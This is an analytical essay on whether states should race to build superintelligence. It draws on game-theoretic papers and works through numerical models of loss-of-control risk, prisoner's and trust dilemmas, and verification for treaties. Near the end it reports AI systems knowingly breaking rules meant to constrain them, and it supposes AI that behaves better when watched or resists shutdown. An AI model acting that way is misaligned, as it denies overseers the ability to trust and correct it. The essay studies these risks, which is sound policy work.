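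In this model, research on controlling AI can increase the danger by encouraging states to race. Suppose it cuts r from 20% to 5%. A state that would have stayed out at 20% now has a reason to race, and the world faces a 5% risk instead of none. If states were going to race anyway, the research is still plainly beneficial. Rendall and colleagues also see a risk that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, as, in their view, the absence of nuclear war has.

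### A bigger prize brings a bigger danger

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that V, r and D, which the model treats as separate, are connected. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It accepts the main argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and examines what that would imply.

Losing control of an AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces would be worse than losing control of a weaker one, because it could also defeat its owner's forces. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in ability. If progress were gradual, rivals could copy it, catch up or intervene. In a rapid jump, developers would have very little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked on a much more capable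 system.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, advocates of racing cannot strengthen their case just by describing a larger prize. Suppose racing for a modest lead has a 98% chance of gaining 100 and a 2% chance of a disaster losing 1,000. The average result is a gain of 78. If racing for a decisive advantage has a 75% chance of gaining 300 and a 25% chance of a disaster losing 3,000, the average result is a loss of 525.

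Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the United States should race partly for safety, because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and do extra work on alignment. Katzke and Futerman object that if the United States is far ahead, China may expect to lose and attack American data centers, while if the race is close enough for China to still hope to win, the United States has no lead that would let it slow down. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety.

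Katzke and Futerman also question whether a controlled AI would serve the state that paid for it. The few people in charge of it, in a company or a government agency, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country and could use it for a coup. Mueller raises a milder version of this problem, noting that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private American company had built. Most other strategic analysts treat "the United States" as a single player that owns the AI.

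### Why states might race anyway

States may race despite the danger because they estimate it differently. If D is ten times V, a government that puts r at 5% has a reason to race, while one that puts it at 20% does not. The more cautious government may also see its rival's project as a threat to its own survival, whatever the rival intends, which would give it a reason to sabotage that project.

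Mistakes also become more likely as the number of developers grows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

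The other main reason is fear of a rival's victory. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. A treaty would change that decision if inspections convinced the United States that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

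The earlier model gives a similar result. Suppose V is 100, D is 1,000, and r is 20% for both countries. A state that races loses 120 on average, even if it is sure to win. If it stops and its rival builds superintelligence anyway, it loses 100 if the rival keeps control and 1,000 if the rival doesn't, or 280 on average. Racing is therefore the less bad choice if the chance that the rival builds it anyway exceeds about 43%. If the state thinks its rival is careless, with a 40% chance of losing control, that threshold drops to about 26%. Distrust of a rival's safety work can thus lead a government to race for safety reasons.

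During the nuclear era, some people rejected any risk of ending humanity, while others preferred death to defeat by a rival. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Nobody can yet calculate r, whereas Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn.

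### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description.

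Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that either description can be right. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gains A, and the other gains B. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

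(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful, before subtracting c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16. The table shows the average results for two values of c.

| Choices | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the other | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the other |
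| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When c is 30, it prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, since being careful yields 60 and accelerating yields 46. But it still prefers to accelerate if its rival accelerates, because it will suffer the shared loss either way.

Fear of disaster is therefore not enough to stop the race. Each country also needs some confidence in the other, and the model shows how much. Being careful is the better choice when the chance that the rival is careful exceeds

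(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

A country has to be more than 53% sure of its rival if c is 30, but only 16% sure if c is 100. The worse both countries think a disaster would be, the less reliable inspections have to be. This favors AI treaties, but only if both governments take the danger seriously.

Fear of losing the race has the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second still gains something from AGI. If it expects to be dominated instead, and B is −100, the gain from accelerating rises from 16 to 40. When c is 30, the race is then a prisoner's dilemma again, and a country does better by accelerating even if it is sure its rival will be cautious. Advocates who stress both domination and loss of control are therefore describing dangers that push governments in opposite directions.

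Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Countries earn money from ordinary AI until then, which can make caution worthwhile while AGI seems distant. In the example with c at 10, suppose each country commits to one approach until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the careful approach has to earn about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. It has to earn 6 more at 50% and 54 more at 90%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to reach agreements early.

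The model simplifies by assuming that AGI always arrives, that both governments agree on the risks, and that a second country that accelerates adds nothing to the danger. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains why the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AGI could cause a catastrophe, even though standard investment theory predicts that actors facing such extreme uncertainty would wait. Tan models the race as a contest to move first in which the players' own choices affect the risk.

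### The strategists' defense

Strategists can reply that the evidence for loss of control is contested. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Strategists have no special knowledge that would settle the question.

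But uncertainty about the risk does not make it small. Suppose a president trusts two advisers equally, and one puts r at 1% and the other at 25%. The average is 13%, which is above the 9% at which racing stops being worthwhile when D is ten times V. To justify racing, the president would need good evidence that the second adviser was wrong.

Another defense is that leaders act on the threats they recognize. Mueller argues that stability depends on what governments believe about AI, right or wrong. If neither Washington nor Beijing worries about losing control, an accurate prediction of their behavior can leave that risk out. This argument defends strategists who predict what governments will do, but not those who advise them, since advisers are supposed to point out dangers that leaders have missed. American strategists did this in the 1950s, when they warned that a surprise attack could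 destroy the country's bombers on the ground.

Some strategists may also assume that familiar safety methods will be enough. Their experience with nuclear accidents, false alarms and unauthorized launches would help with AI that makes mistakes. But an AI system might also behave better when it is being watched, or try to stop people from shutting it down. Missiles don't pose these problems, so nuclear specialists need to learn about them from AI researchers.

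### What changed in 2026

Loss of control has become harder to leave out of the analysis. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. They cite reports by OpenAI, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute on security incidents that summer. This disobedience mainly weakens the claim that AI will simply do what its owner wants. It is not evidence that people cannot stop an AI.

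According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has argued against regulating AI because of the danger of losing ground to competitors. But it has loosened export controls on some powerful chips, which does not fit an all-out race.

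China is not obviously racing, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold. Fear of a rival could then outweigh fear of losing control of AI, even if neither government wanted to race at first.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries can cooperate only if they share a view of the danger and can check each other's conduct. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's project but also more likely to underestimate the danger from their own.
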